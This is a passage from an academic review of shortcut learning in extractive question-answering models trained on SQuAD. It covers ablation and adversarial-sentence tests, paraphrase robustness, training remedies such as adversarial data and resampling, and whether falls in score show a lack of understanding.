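Sen and Saffari then shortened the questions. BERT's F1 fell from 75.6 to 36.4 when it was given only the first half of each question, and to 22.8 with only the first word, but rose to 49.5 with no question at all. Half of the development questions are unanswerable, so a model that always abstains gets about 50, and the 49.5 doesn't prove that BERT can answer without the question. Sugawara and colleagues ran the same test, and their BERT model abstained every time. On SQuAD 1.1, where a model can't abstain, it scored 12.0 without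 the question.

Shuffling the passage's sentences lowered F1 from 75.6 to 70.5. Sugawara and colleagues found a drop of only 1.2 points on the same dataset with BERT-large, so sentence order seems to matter little for a good model.

F1 fell more, by 6.1 points, when Sen and Saffari added a filler word ("really", "definitely" or "actually") to the question, as in "Who really was the Norse leader". This is a sign of oversensitivity, though part of the drop may again come from abstaining.

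BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 could appear to handle negation well simply by abstaining whenever a question contains a word like "n't" or "never". In the training data, 85% of the questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable. When Sen and Saffari negated questions, for example by turning "was" into "wasn't", this model almost never gave the original answer. Models trained on the other four datasets, which lack such a strong pattern, gave the original answer much more often.

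A model may also disregard words that matter. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) measured how much each word of a question contributed to the answer of QANet, a leading SQuAD model at the time. Their method moves in small steps from an empty question to the real one and adds up how strongly each word affects the probability of the model's answer at each step.

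One question asks whose place Kubiak took after Super Bowl XXIV. QANet changed its answer when the sentence "After Champ Bowl XXV, Crowton took the place of Jeff Dean" was added to the passage. The added sentence is about a different event and different people, but "Super", the word that distinguishes the two events, had contributed little to QANet's original answer.

Mudrakarta and colleagues checked whether this holds more generally, using 1,000 added sentences from a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang that resemble an answer to the question without being one. The added sentence fooled QANet in 37% of cases when it lacked a noun or adjective that had contributed strongly to the original answer, and in 60% of the other cases. The difference fits a model that relies on a few particular words. It also fits a model that weights all shared words equally, because a sentence that lacks one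 of the question's words resembles the question less. Comparing these cases with sentences that lack a word of low importance would distinguish the two explanations.

### Evidence in SQuAD's favour

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested whether models need both the question and the passage. For each dataset, they trained one model with meaningless questions and another with meaningless passages. Scores are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other datasets.

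| Dataset | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN (news) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What (news) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test (names) | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |

In the other three datasets, the model fills a gap in a sentence by choosing from a list of candidates. On one of them, Who-did-What, it got more than three quarters of its usual score without a proper question, compared with less than a fifth on SQuAD. Kaushik and Lipton said SQuAD was designed with unusual care.

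The format explains some of SQuAD's advantage. A question in Who-did-What has 3.5 candidates on average, so guessing gives nearly 30%, while a SQuAD passage has thousands of possible spans. More importantly, the test only rules out models that use just the question or just the passage. Matching the question's words to the passage requires both, so a model that did nothing else would produce the same pattern of results as a model that reads.

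The simple rule also leaves much of the performance of better models unexplained. The network that Weissenborn and colleagues built around it scored 56.2, while BERT later exceeded 90. Better models must be doing something more, such as matching synonyms, using word order or telling similar candidates apart, and some of that is part of reading.

### Answers the model already knows

Current language models also keep much of their performance on damaged text, and shortcuts are only one possible reason. A model may already have learned the answer, or it may have memorised the test. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They did not test SQuAD, and most of their experiments used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

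They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives the damage:

share kept = (score on damaged text − chance) / (score on normal text − chance)

For example, if guessing would give 33%, a model that falls from 90% to 60% keeps 47% of its advantage over guessing. After Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed every noun from MNLI, a widely used inference dataset, the systems that answer without first reasoning kept between 36% and 72% of their advantage. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models, they kept only 14% to 29%.

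MNLI has been public for years, so models might have memorised it. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had language models write new sentence pairs based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. When nouns were removed from the pairs, all eight language models tested kept more of their advantage on pairs written in MNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on pairs written without its known cues (37% to 57%). No model can have memorised the new pairs, so this difference suggests that the models use shortcuts. The models were also no more robust on items whose text occurred in a public collection of training data. The study can't rule out that memorisation contributes to commercial models' scores on MNLI itself, because their training data are secret.

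Knowledge of biology was the more likely explanation on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages. Five models kept between 64% and 89% of their advantage over guessing when they answered yes-or-no questions without the evidence. A simple program that used only the wording of the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the wording probably didn't give the answers away.

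A model could also answer SQuAD questions from facts it learned in training, because the passages come from Wikipedia and most of the questions are about real people, places and events. If a current model answers correctly when the passage's words are shuffled, it may have matched words or it may have already learned the fact. Asking the same questions without any passage would show how many it can answer from training alone. For BERT, the anonymised test already rules out prior knowledge, because the model can't have learned facts about a placeholder such as "noun 27".

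### Which cues depend on the answer's own words

A rewording test can only disturb cues that depend on the answer's wording. The table returns to the earlier question, "After which war did the factory close?", and the sentence "The factory closed after the Second World War". It shows what should happen to each cue if a tester changes the answer to "World War II" or makes a control edit, such as changing "factory" to "plant".

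| Cue | Answer reworded | Control edit in the same sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the question | Mostly intact | Weakened |
| Expected answer type | Intact if the new form is recognisable | Intact |
| Position in the passage | Intact | Intact |
| One sentence is enough | Intact | Intact |
| Familiarity with the answer's name | May be lost | Intact |

A model that relies on shared words should therefore do well when only the answer's wording changes. It would still find "factory" and "closed" next to the name of a war. The exception is an answer that repeats part of the question, as "Second World War" does with "war". Replacing it with "the conflict of 1939–45" would remove a shared word and make the answer's type harder to recognise.

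Answer type is the cue most likely to cause failures in a rewording test. "Eleven" and "11" are both numbers, and most models will have been trained on plenty of each. But rewording "to avoid trivialization" as "so that nobody would trivialize it" makes it longer than most SQuAD answers and less like a typical one. The simple network of Weissenborn and colleagues can't return more than ten words, which rules out about 5% of the original answers.

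Of the tests by Sugawara and colleagues, the one that replaces numbers with random ones comes closest to changing the answers. It renames the answers that contain numbers, yet it lowered F1 by only 2.0 points. Even if the whole loss fell on the fifth of questions whose answers are dates or other numbers, F1 on those questions would drop by about 10 points. BERT seems to recognise a number as a possible answer whatever its value.

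The control edit should do more harm to a model that matches words. If "plant" replaces "factory" and another sentence mentions a factory and a different war, such a model may well choose the wrong war. Large losses on the control edits would point to word matching. If a model loses many points on reworded answers but few on the controls, word matching is an unlikely cause. The first things to check are then whether the model recognises the new form as the right type of answer and whether it depended on the old name.

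## Why does training favour these cues, and can different training data remove them?

Training makes the annotated answers more probable, whether the model gets there by reading or by a shortcut. The quantity that training lowers is the loss. For the start of one answer it is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct word.

As an invented example, suppose a training set has 1,000 "when" questions, each about a 150-word passage, and that 900 of the passages contain one date and the other 100 contain two. An untrained model that gives every word a 1/150 probability of being the start of the answer has an average loss of 5.0. Once it has learned to pick a date, it might give the correct start a probability of 0.95 when there is one date and half that when there are two, which brings its average loss down to 0.12. Learning to pick a date therefore removes almost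 98% of the loss, and learning to work out which of two dates the question asks about could remove only another 0.07. A large model may also memorise the 100 difficult answers, which lowers the loss without any reading.

### Easy and hard versions of the same question

If this account is right, a model should learn shortcuts first, and should learn the harder skill badly when few training questions require it. SQuAD doesn't mark which questions a shortcut can answer, so Lai, Zhang and colleagues made an easy and a hard version of thousands of SQuAD questions for *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021). A shortcut is enough to answer the easy version, but the hard version requires recognising a paraphrase. They built one dataset for "question word matching" (QWM) and one for "simple matching" (SpM).

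| | QWM-Para | SpM-Para |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Pick the only name, date or place that fits the question word | Pick the answer from a sentence that repeats the question's words |
| What a program paraphrases | The question | The sentence containing the answer |
| Easy version | Passage without the sentences that mention other candidates | Passage with both the original sentence and its paraphrase |
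| Hard version | Whole passage | Passage with only the paraphrase |
| Pairs for training / testing | 6,306 / 766 | 7,562 / 952 |

In one example from QWM-Para, the question is who was named the most influential music girl, and the passage describes Beyoncé as the most powerful female musician. The passage also mentions Lisa, so the model has to connect the two descriptions. The easy version leaves out the sentence about Lisa, so Beyoncé is the only person left. For SpM-Para, the researchers kept only paraphrases that contained the answer word for word, so neither dataset rewords the answer.

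A manual check of 80 training questions found 76 answerable. The shortcut worked for 36 of the 40 easy versions, and 30 of the 36 answerable hard versions required the paraphrase.

Lai and colleagues then trained BiDAF and BERT on mixtures containing 0% to 90% easy versions, five times per mixture. For both models and both datasets, F1 on the hard test questions fell as the share of easy training questions rose. BiDAF's score on the hard questions in QWM-Para fell from 69 to 55. Scores on the easy questions changed little.

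One passage says that Martin Luther entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. BiDAF correctly answered the question of when he graduated after training only on hard versions. When more than 70% of the training examples were easy versions, it failed to connect "graduate" with the master's degree and got the hard version wrong.

BiDAF may also have done worse because it saw fewer paraphrases, even if the easy questions did no harm. The training set stayed the same size, so a mixture with 90% easy versions contains only about 630 hard ones, a tenth of the original number. Training a model on those 630 hard questions alone would distinguish between the two explanations.

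The evidence that shortcuts are easier to learn is more direct. With 1,000 training pairs from QWM-Para, BERT reached an F1 of 90 on its training questions after 250 steps with the easy versions and 350 with the hard ones. Lai and colleagues also hid part of BERT's last layer from the component that picks the answer span. To reach an F1 of 91, BERT needed 96 of the layer's units on the easy versions and 384 on the hard ones.

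The order of learning also fits this explanation. In the first 300 steps on QWM-Para, BiDAF's score rose much faster on easy questions than on hard ones. When 90% of the training questions were easy versions, the hard score then barely moved for 800 steps, while the easy score stayed at about 85. When only 10% were easy versions, the gap between the two scores peaked at 27 points and narrowed to 24, and the hard score passed 60.

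A gap of 24 points is still large for a model trained mostly on hard questions. Lai and colleagues suspected that the models were guessing among the names that fitted the question word, which succeeds more often when there are fewer such names. To test this, they replaced the names in the hard passages with random ones of any type, so the answer to a "who" question might be "America". After training only on these hard questions, both models scored about the same on easy and hard versions. Much of the remaining gap had therefore come from guessing by answer type. However, replacing the names produces some very odd sentences, and the researchers tested the method only on passages altered in the same way.

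### Which shortcut do models learn first?

The real SQuAD contains several shortcuts at once. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared three of them: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, and picking the only name of the right type. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that all three shortcuts could answer, then tested them on questions where only one or none worked. The models scored highest when the first-sentence shortcut worked, and that score rose sharply within a few hundred training steps. They also scored higher when either of the other two worked than when none did, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

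To measure how easy each shortcut is to learn, Shinoda and colleagues used minimum description length. The procedure trains a model on a small part of the data, has it predict the answers in the next part, adds that part to the training data, and repeats this until the data run out. The cost of the whole dataset in bits is

L = Σ −log₂ p(correct answer)

where each probability comes from a model that has not yet seen that answer. An answer with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten. A low total means that the model needed few examples to predict the rest. This table gives the cost, in thousands of bits, of datasets in which only one shortcut works.

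| Shortcut that works | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | Natural Questions, BERT | Natural Questions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Answer type | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

The SQuAD sets have 1,400 questions and the others 4,000, so the measure's values are comparable only within a dataset. On Natural Questions, the first-sentence shortcut has by far the lowest value. On SQuAD the differences are small, and for RoBERTa word matching has a lower value than the first-sentence shortcut, although RoBERTa also preferred the first sentence in the earlier test. The measure therefore predicts the models' preferences only roughly.

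Shinoda and colleagues next varied the share of training questions on which a shortcut fails, using BERT and 5,000 SQuAD questions. For the first-sentence shortcut, when 70% of the training questions had their answer elsewhere, BERT did equally well whether or not the answer was in the first sentence. Ko and colleagues counted 68% of such questions in the ordinary SQuAD training set. This probably explains why BERT, trained normally, does as well on later sentences as on the first, even though position is easy to learn.

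No such balance worked for word matching or answer type. With almost every mixture, BERT still scored higher on questions where the shortcut worked. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that adding counterexamples is not enough for these two shortcuts. Alternatively, questions without matching words, or with several candidate answers, may be harder, in which case some gap would remain even for a model that used no shortcut.

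### Training on misleading sentences

The first attempts to retrain SQuAD models used the misleading sentences from Jia and Liang's 2017 test. After training on them, BiDAF did well on the same test, but its F1 fell by more than 30% when the sentences were at the start of the passage and contained different false answers. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, attribute this to two new shortcuts. A model could learn to ignore the last sentence of a passage, because the misleading sentence had always been placed there, and to avoid the false answers, because they came from a short fixed list that used "Chicago" for any place.

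Wang and Bansal put the added sentences in random positions and drew the false answers from all SQuAD training answers of the same type. They used a stronger version of BiDAF, and a fifth of its training examples contained an added sentence. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training data | No added sentence | Added at the end | Added at the start | Added at random | At the start, other false answers |
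|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With sentences at the end | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied sentences | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Training with the original method raised the model's score by 37 points on that method's own test, but by only 5 on the test in the last column. Training with the varied sentences raised it by about 35 points on all four tests. Varying the sentences' position mattered more than varying the false answers. A model trained with random positions but the old fixed list of false answers still scored 73.7 on the test in the last column.

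The gain therefore carries over to new positions and new false answers. But every test sentence was made the same way, by changing a few words of the question and turning it into a statement. A model could learn to avoid taking answers from any sentence that repeats the question with one word swapped, and Wang and Bansal did not test whether such a model does better on a reworded passage. They also marked synonyms and antonyms in the model's input, which made swapped words easier to detect. This raised F1 to 78.9 with the added sentence at the end and to 84.5 without it. About a third of the remaining errors were answers taken from the added sentence, and most of the others were on questions that the model got wrong anyway.

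Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, report a much better result on Jia and Liang's test. They trained ELECTRA, a model of about BERT's size, on a mix of 80% SQuAD and 20% passages with misleading sentences, and EM rose from 68.9 to 88.4. Adding training to score the correct answer above other names of the same type in the passage raised EM to 89.9.

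These scores are hard to believe, because EM on ordinary SQuAD questions also rose, from 85.5 to 90.7. That would put a model with 110 million parameters level with ANNA, whose EM of 90.6 is the highest in the leaderboard results above. The researchers retrained the model on 10,570 SQuAD questions and tested it on a development set of exactly the same size, so it may well have seen the test questions during retraining. They left tests on other kinds of misleading text to future work.

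### Paraphrased questions

Training on more varied questions can also weaken word matching. Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, built two test sets from SQuAD's development questions. For the first, a program made small changes, such as "inconsistent with" for "incompatible with", and two people had to agree that the meaning was the same. For the second, they rewrote 56 questions by hand, using words that appear near a wrong answer in the passage.

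One of the 56 questions asks in what year *Doctor Who* began being shown in HDTV. The answer is 2009, but the passage also says that 826 instalments "have been televised since 1963". The new question asks since what year *Doctor Who* has been televised in HDTV, and the model's answer changes to 1963.

Gan and Ng then added 25,000 machine-paraphrased questions to the training data, using a different kind of paraphrase for each test set. The table shows F1 scores. DrQA is another span-extraction model from the same period as BiDAF.

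| Test | Model | Original questions | Paraphrased questions | Paraphrased, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes (1,062 questions) | BERT | 90.8 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| | DrQA | 76.3 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| | BiDAF | 76.9 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| Words from near a wrong answer (56 questions) | BERT | 89.3 | 63.2 | 73.9 |
| | DrQA | 81.0 | 48.9 | 49.9 |
| | BiDAF | 81.6 | 38.3 | 47.5 |

The models' scores fell far more when the new words pointed to a wrong answer, as one would expect if they match words. Retraining recovered between a third and three quarters of the loss caused by small changes. On the 56 harder questions, BERT got 46 exactly right in their original form, 32 after rewriting and 39 after retraining, while DrQA got just one more right after retraining.

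Scores on the full development set fell only slightly, by at most 1.3 points. But Gan and Ng matched each set of training paraphrases to one of the two tests and report no results for the other pairing. The gain carries over to new questions of the same kind, but it is unknown whether it extends to other kinds of rewording. Wu and colleagues retrained on paraphrased passages and found hardly any additional benefit on reworded text.

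### Questions without an answer

Training on the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 might teach a model to check that the text supports an answer, instead of picking the span that best fits the question. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained three models on each version of the dataset and then added misleading sentences to the passages of answerable questions.

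| Model | Trained on 1.1 | Trained on 2.0 | Trained on 2.0, abstaining not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

Models trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, seemed to do worse than those trained on 1.1 partly because they could abstain. In many cases, they correctly rejected the added sentence as an answer but then abstained, ranking the correct span second. When Tran and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the 2.0 models scored 5 to 7 points higher than the 1.1 models. A user can remove that option only when every question is known to have an answer.

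This gain mostly carries over to other datasets. Tran and colleagues added misleading sentences to passages from five of them. On four, the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 did better on average, by 2.9 to 5.2 points. On the fifth, HotpotQA, they did worse on average because SpanBERT scored low. However, all five tests used the same type of attack, and a different type revealed a new weakness.

For this second attack, Tran and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the question's wording but puts "not" before an adjective. One question asks what choice is typically left independent, and the added sentence says that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". The real answer, "encoding", is still in the passage. The F1 of the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell by 57 to 61 points. On 38% to 45% of the questions, they switched from a correct answer to abstaining.

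The researchers suspect that these models find the sentence most similar to the question and abstain if it contradicts the question, without checking the rest of the passage. That would be a new shortcut, learned from questions meant to discourage the old one. The models could abstain in this test, so some of the loss might disappear if they had to answer. But on another 18% to 23% of the questions, they switched to a wrong span, and forcing them to answer wouldn't fix those errors.

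### Questions written to fool a model

People can also write training questions while a model tries to answer them, and earn a bonus for each one it gets wrong. If the model relies on a shortcut, the writers will look for questions on which that shortcut fails. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, using passages from Wikipedia. They randomly assigned workers to write questions that fool BERT, questions that fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions, and trained models on equal numbers of each kind.

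RoBERTa scored 49.2 EM on new questions that had fooled BERT after training on such questions, and 42.9 after training on ordinary ones. On the development set of the original dataset, a version of Natural Questions, it scored 41.4 after training on the fooling questions and 51.0 after training on the ordinary ones. Models trained on fooling questions usually did better on other fooling questions but worse on a collection of 12 other datasets. Mixing the new questions with the original training data gave similar results.

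Questions that fool a model are expensive to collect from human writers, so Bartolo and colleagues (2021) used a program to generate more of them in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*. They started from AdversarialQA, a set of human-written questions about SQuAD passages that had fooled BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa.

1. One model marks stretches of a passage that could be answers.
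2. A second model, trained on AdversarialQA and 10,000 SQuAD questions, writes a question for each of them.
3. Six question-answering models try to answer it. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays. If at least two agree on another answer, that becomes the gold answer. Otherwise the program discards the question.

Bartolo and colleagues trained a large RoBERTa model on about 315,000 such questions, and then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. They also paid people to write new questions that the finished models would answer incorrectly, and assigned each person to a model at random. The middle columns of the table give F1 on the three parts of AdversarialQA.

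| Training data | Fooled BiDAF | Fooled BERT | Fooled RoBERTa | New questions that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| + AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| + synthetic questions on SQuAD passages | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| + 1.5 million on other passages | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

The last column is the best test of whether these remedies transfer, because people could try any trick they liked. Training on AdversarialQA added 27 points of F1 on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa, but people fooled the new model only slightly less often, so most of that gain was apparently specific to the old questions. The synthetic questions added much less on the old tests but halved how often people fooled the model. Adding another 1.5 million synthetic questions, about other Wikipedia passages, made the model easier to fool again.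 It may have helped that the first synthetic questions were about SQuAD passages, as were the questions people wrote to fool the model.

Training on the synthetic questions also raised scores on nine of twelve other datasets and on a set of small tests of particular skills. One of those skills is telling a profession from a nationality, which the model failed to do when it answered "engineer" to a question about Arthur Woolf's nationality. Bartolo and colleagues did not reword any passages, so their results don't show whether this training would help the model answer correctly from the paraphrased sentence about Woolf.

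### Does the reliance on shortcuts itself go down?

Most of these studies count a better score on another dataset as a sign of better reading, but a model can also improve by using shortcuts more if that dataset has the same regularities as SQuAD. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) therefore measured models' reliance on shortcuts directly. They split SQuAD's development questions into two groups, for example by whether the answer is close to a word from the question, and compared a model's EM on each. They also compared human annotators' answers for seven such features and found a considerable gap only for answer length, so most of the models' gaps are not simply due to harder questions.

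Mikula and colleagues then tried three remedies on BERT, each targeting one feature at a time. All three keep SQuAD's questions but change how much each question counts in training.

- Resampling repeats the rarer kind of question until both kinds are equally common.
- LearnedMixin combines the model's predictions during training with those of a second model that uses the shortcut. If the second model already gets a question right, little loss is left, so the main model learns mostly from the other questions.
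- Confidence regularisation trains the model to be less certain about questions that the shortcut can answer.

Only resampling consistently lowered the model's reliance on the targeted feature, and it lowered average F1 on three other datasets by about half a point. LearnedMixin reduced reliance most on average but lowered F1 on the other datasets by 5.3 points. Confidence regularisation raised F1 on those datasets by 2.3 points. In its best case, it targeted the distance between the answer and the question's words and raised F1 on Natural Questions by 7.5 points, but the model's reliance on that distance increased. Reducing reliance on one shortcut also tended to increase reliance on others.

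A later study supports the idea that the datasets share their shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained a large RoBERTa model on each of six datasets and measured how much its accuracy on SQuAD fell, on average, when one of the tested shortcuts stopped working.

| Training data | Average relative drop |
|---|---|
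| AdversarialQA | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 3.1% |
| SQuAD | 3.2% |
| Natural Questions | 3.2% |
| TriviaQA | 15.3% |
| SearchQA | 16.2% |

Models trained on the two automatically labelled datasets, where renaming hurt performance so much, also rely on SQuAD's shortcuts far more than models trained on the other datasets. Štefánik and colleagues found that picking whichever of several SQuAD models scores best on NewsQA or Natural Questions can mean picking one that relies on shortcuts 23% more. Gains on other datasets are therefore weaker evidence that the remedies work. The case against training on questions written to fool models is also weaker, because the lower scores that Kaushik and colleagues found on other datasets need not mean worse reading.

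AdversarialQA is best by this direct measure, although its advantage over SQuAD is small. Mikula and colleagues had also found that, of the other datasets they tried, only AdversarialQA reduced reliance on every feature for which the models' gap was larger than the human one.

Training on many tasks may do more to reduce reliance on these features. Flan-T5, which was trained on more than 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, had gaps almost as small as the human annotators'. But variety alone doesn't seem to be enough, because T0, which was also trained on many tasks but not on SQuAD, relied on the features even more than the models trained only on SQuAD did.

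## Does a fall in score show that a model does not understand the text?

When a paraphrase moved "British engineer Arthur Woolf" to the start of its sentence, a SQuAD model's answer about his nationality changed from "British" to "engineer". It is tempting to conclude that the model never understood the sentence. The argument has three steps:

1. A reader who understands a passage gives the same answer when the wording changes and the meaning does not.
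2. The model gives a different answer.
3. Therefore, the model does not understand the passage.

The claim that a model does not understand the text can be weak or strong. The weakest version is that the model uses some shortcut, and a few clear errors may be enough to show that. A stronger version is that the model's score overstates its ability to read, and showing that requires a fair sample of valid questions. The strongest version is that the model understands nothing, in which case all its correct answers must come from shortcuts too.

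### Readers who understand also make mistakes

The first step is only roughly true of people, who skim, get tired and misread. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish competence (the underlying ability) from performance (what someone does on a particular occasion). A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that researchers usually doubt that a language model's success shows competence, but accept its failure as proof that competence is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that one test can neither establish nor rule out an ability in current models.

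A paraphrase can make a question test a skill besides reading. To date Joseph Willard's death from the paraphrased sentence, a reader had to add one to 1803, so a model that fails may have understood the sentence but not done the sum. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar case. Language models matched people on letter puzzles that use the normal alphabet, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One group concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly.

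Tests can also favour people. In a study of deeply nested sentences, people received training and feedback, while the language models got no examples. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as people. This objection hardly applies to span-extraction models, which train on SQuAD before testing, but it matters for chat models given a passage without examples.

A wrong answer shows that a bad method produced it, but the model may also contain a better one. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that had learned a general method for a kind of addition, while answers they had memorised earlier still interfered with it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes an opposing view from Katzir, who argues that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. A span-extraction model does not get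 nervous, and it returns the same span every time it gets the same text, but it can still contain two competing methods.

The fairest way to judge a model's drop in score is to compare it with people's drop on the same altered text. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against expecting near-perfect scores from a model while excusing people's errors.

### Other reasons for a different answer

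A fall in score does not show that the model made more errors if the edit changed the meaning or the scorer marked correct answers wrong. Such mistakes could account for much of the drop on paraphrased passages. Even a real error may have a cause other than a failure to understand, since the new text may contain words that were rare in the training data or differ from that data in some other way.

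In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a way to test whether a fall in score shows that a model does not understand the text. They train the model a little more on altered examples, then test it again on both original and altered ones.

| Altered examples after extra training | Original examples after extra training | Likely cause of the first drop |
|---|---|---|
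| Score recovers | Score holds | The training data lacked such examples |
| Score stays low | Score holds | The model itself has a weakness |
| Score may recover | Score falls | The altered examples conflict with the original ones or have regularities of their own |

In natural language inference, adding "and true is true" to a sentence sharply lowered scores, but one model recovered over 90% of the loss after training on 100 examples with the added phrase. The original training data had contained nothing like it. Misspelled words also lowered scores, but extra training on them barely helped, which points to a weakness in the model.

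Extra training on paraphrased SQuAD passages barely improved the models' performance on reworded text. By this method, that would mean the fault lies in the models. But faulty test questions would produce the same result, because no amount of training can help a model find an answer that the paraphrase has removed. The method can therefore identify a cause only when the altered questions are sound.

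A gap in the training data is a less serious fault than a weakness of the model, but it still counts against the claim that the model can read, because people can ignore "and true is true" without first practicing on 100 examples.

### Sentences that mislead models but not people

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) avoided paraphrasing because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Instead, they kept the original text of the passage and added a misleading sentence at the end.

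1. A program changes the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" now asks about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. The program picks a false answer of roughly the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. It turns both into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and other workers reject sentences that contradict the real answer.

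This produced up to five sentences per question. The table gives F1 on SQuAD development questions with one of these sentences chosen at random, and with whichever sentence led to the worst answer. (The average for the random sentence comes from the scores that Jia and Liang list for each model.)

| Who answers | No added sentence | Random sentence | Worst sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen models, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
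| BiDAF | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

Taking the worst of five attempts lowers anyone's score. Only 27% of people's wrong answers in the worst-case test came from the added sentence. With the random sentence, which gives a fairer comparison, the models lost 29 points and people lost 3.

The usual alternatives to a lack of understanding don't explain this fall in score. Jia and Liang read 100 of the added sentences that had misled a version of BiDAF, and only one could be taken as answering the question. The sentence containing the real answer had not changed, so unfamiliar wording can't have hidden it. When the four models they studied most closely failed, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

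The pattern of errors also points to word matching. Of the questions that this version of BiDAF still got right, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. The model was more likely to stay correct when the sentence containing the real answer also closely resembled the question.

Liu and colleagues tried their extra training on this test. With 400 examples, BiDAF regained more than 60% of the score it had lost, but its score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by 7%. They suspect that the model had learned to exploit the added sentence's fixed position.

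These results are strong evidence that the 2017 models used a shortcut. They are weaker evidence about how often the shortcut fails in practice, because few Wikipedia paragraphs end with a sentence written to resemble the question.

### Changes of meaning that models miss

A model that is misled by the sentence about NBC is undersensitive, because it treats a sentence about a different company as if it answered the question. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) looks for the same fault by changing the question. One passage says that the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When asked for the fort's new name, BERT-large gave "San Mateo" a probability of 98%. When the question instead asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed to after the Spanish attack, the probability rose to 99%.

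Welbl and colleagues wrote a program that replaced names in a question with other names of the same type until BERT gave its old answer with a higher probability than before. BERT had been trained on SQuAD 2.0, so it could decline to answer. With up to 7,680 tries per question, the program succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had answered. Welbl and colleagues read 100 of the successful changes and judged that 84 produced a question with a different answer or none. The program therefore found a valid change for roughly 46% of these questions.

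This figure is a worst case because the program searched for name changes that BERT would miss. Even when limited to 32 candidate names and a single replacement, it succeeded on 34% of questions, but a 1.3% chance of success per name would be enough to produce that rate. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often BERT would miss a changed name chosen at random.

A model trained on SQuAD 1.1 did worse, keeping its answer on 70% of questions in the smaller search. That figure is hard to interpret because the model can't abstain, and the old answer may be as good a choice as any. The higher probability it gives that answer is still odd, since one would expect the model to become less certain.

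Welbl and colleagues then added altered questions to the training data, with "no answer" as the correct response. The success rate of the largest search fell from 54.7% to 18.9%. F1 on answerable questions also fell, from 77.1 to 72.2, so part of the improvement may come from the model abstaining more often.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They trained a smaller BERT on SQuAD 1.1 passages that contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number, and tested it on passages with several. F1 on questions about numbers was 48.0, compared with 80.5 for a model trained on both kinds of passage. Adding altered questions to the training data raised the score from 48.0 to 58.9. The model had learned to pick the only number in the passage, and training on altered questions made it use the rest of the question somewhat more.

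#### One word in a football report

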